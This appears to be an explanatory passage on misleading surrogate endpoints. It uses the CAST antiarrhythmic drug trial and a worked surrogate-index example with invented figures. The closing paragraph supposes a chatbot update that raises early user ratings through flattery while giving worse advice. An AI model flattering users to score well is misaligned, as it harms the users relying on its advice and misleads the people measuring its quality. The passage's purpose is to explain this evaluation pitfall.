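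The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) shows how badly a plausible surrogate can fail. People with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress these beats. The trial randomly assigned patients whose irregular beats had responded to a drug in a preliminary phase to continue with a drug or take a placebo. After an average of about ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking the corresponding placebos (3.5%).

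Irregular heartbeats failed Prentice's condition as a surrogate for death. The drugs suppressed these beats, which should have reduced deaths if the drugs' whole effect had passed through the surrogate. But the drugs could also trigger fatal heart rhythms, a danger that counting ordinary irregular beats did not capture.

A surrogate index based on irregular beats would have failed too. Suppose, using invented figures, that older records showed that 10% of patients with frequent irregular beats died, compared with 5% of the others. If 20% of patients on the drugs and 80% of those on placebo had frequent irregular beats, the index would predict death rates of 6% and 9%. The drugs would have seemed to save lives, when they actually more than doubled the death rate. Adding other early results to the index would have helped only if those results reflected the drugs' tendency to cause fatal rhythms.

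A chatbot company could make the same mistake. Its records might show that users who rate the chatbot highly in their first week tend to report better results a year later. If an update then raises first-week ratings through flattery, an index built on those records will predict better results, even if users get worse advice. The company cannot detect this from its records if no earlier version flattered users in this way. It would have to follow a random sample of users of the old and new versions for the full year.
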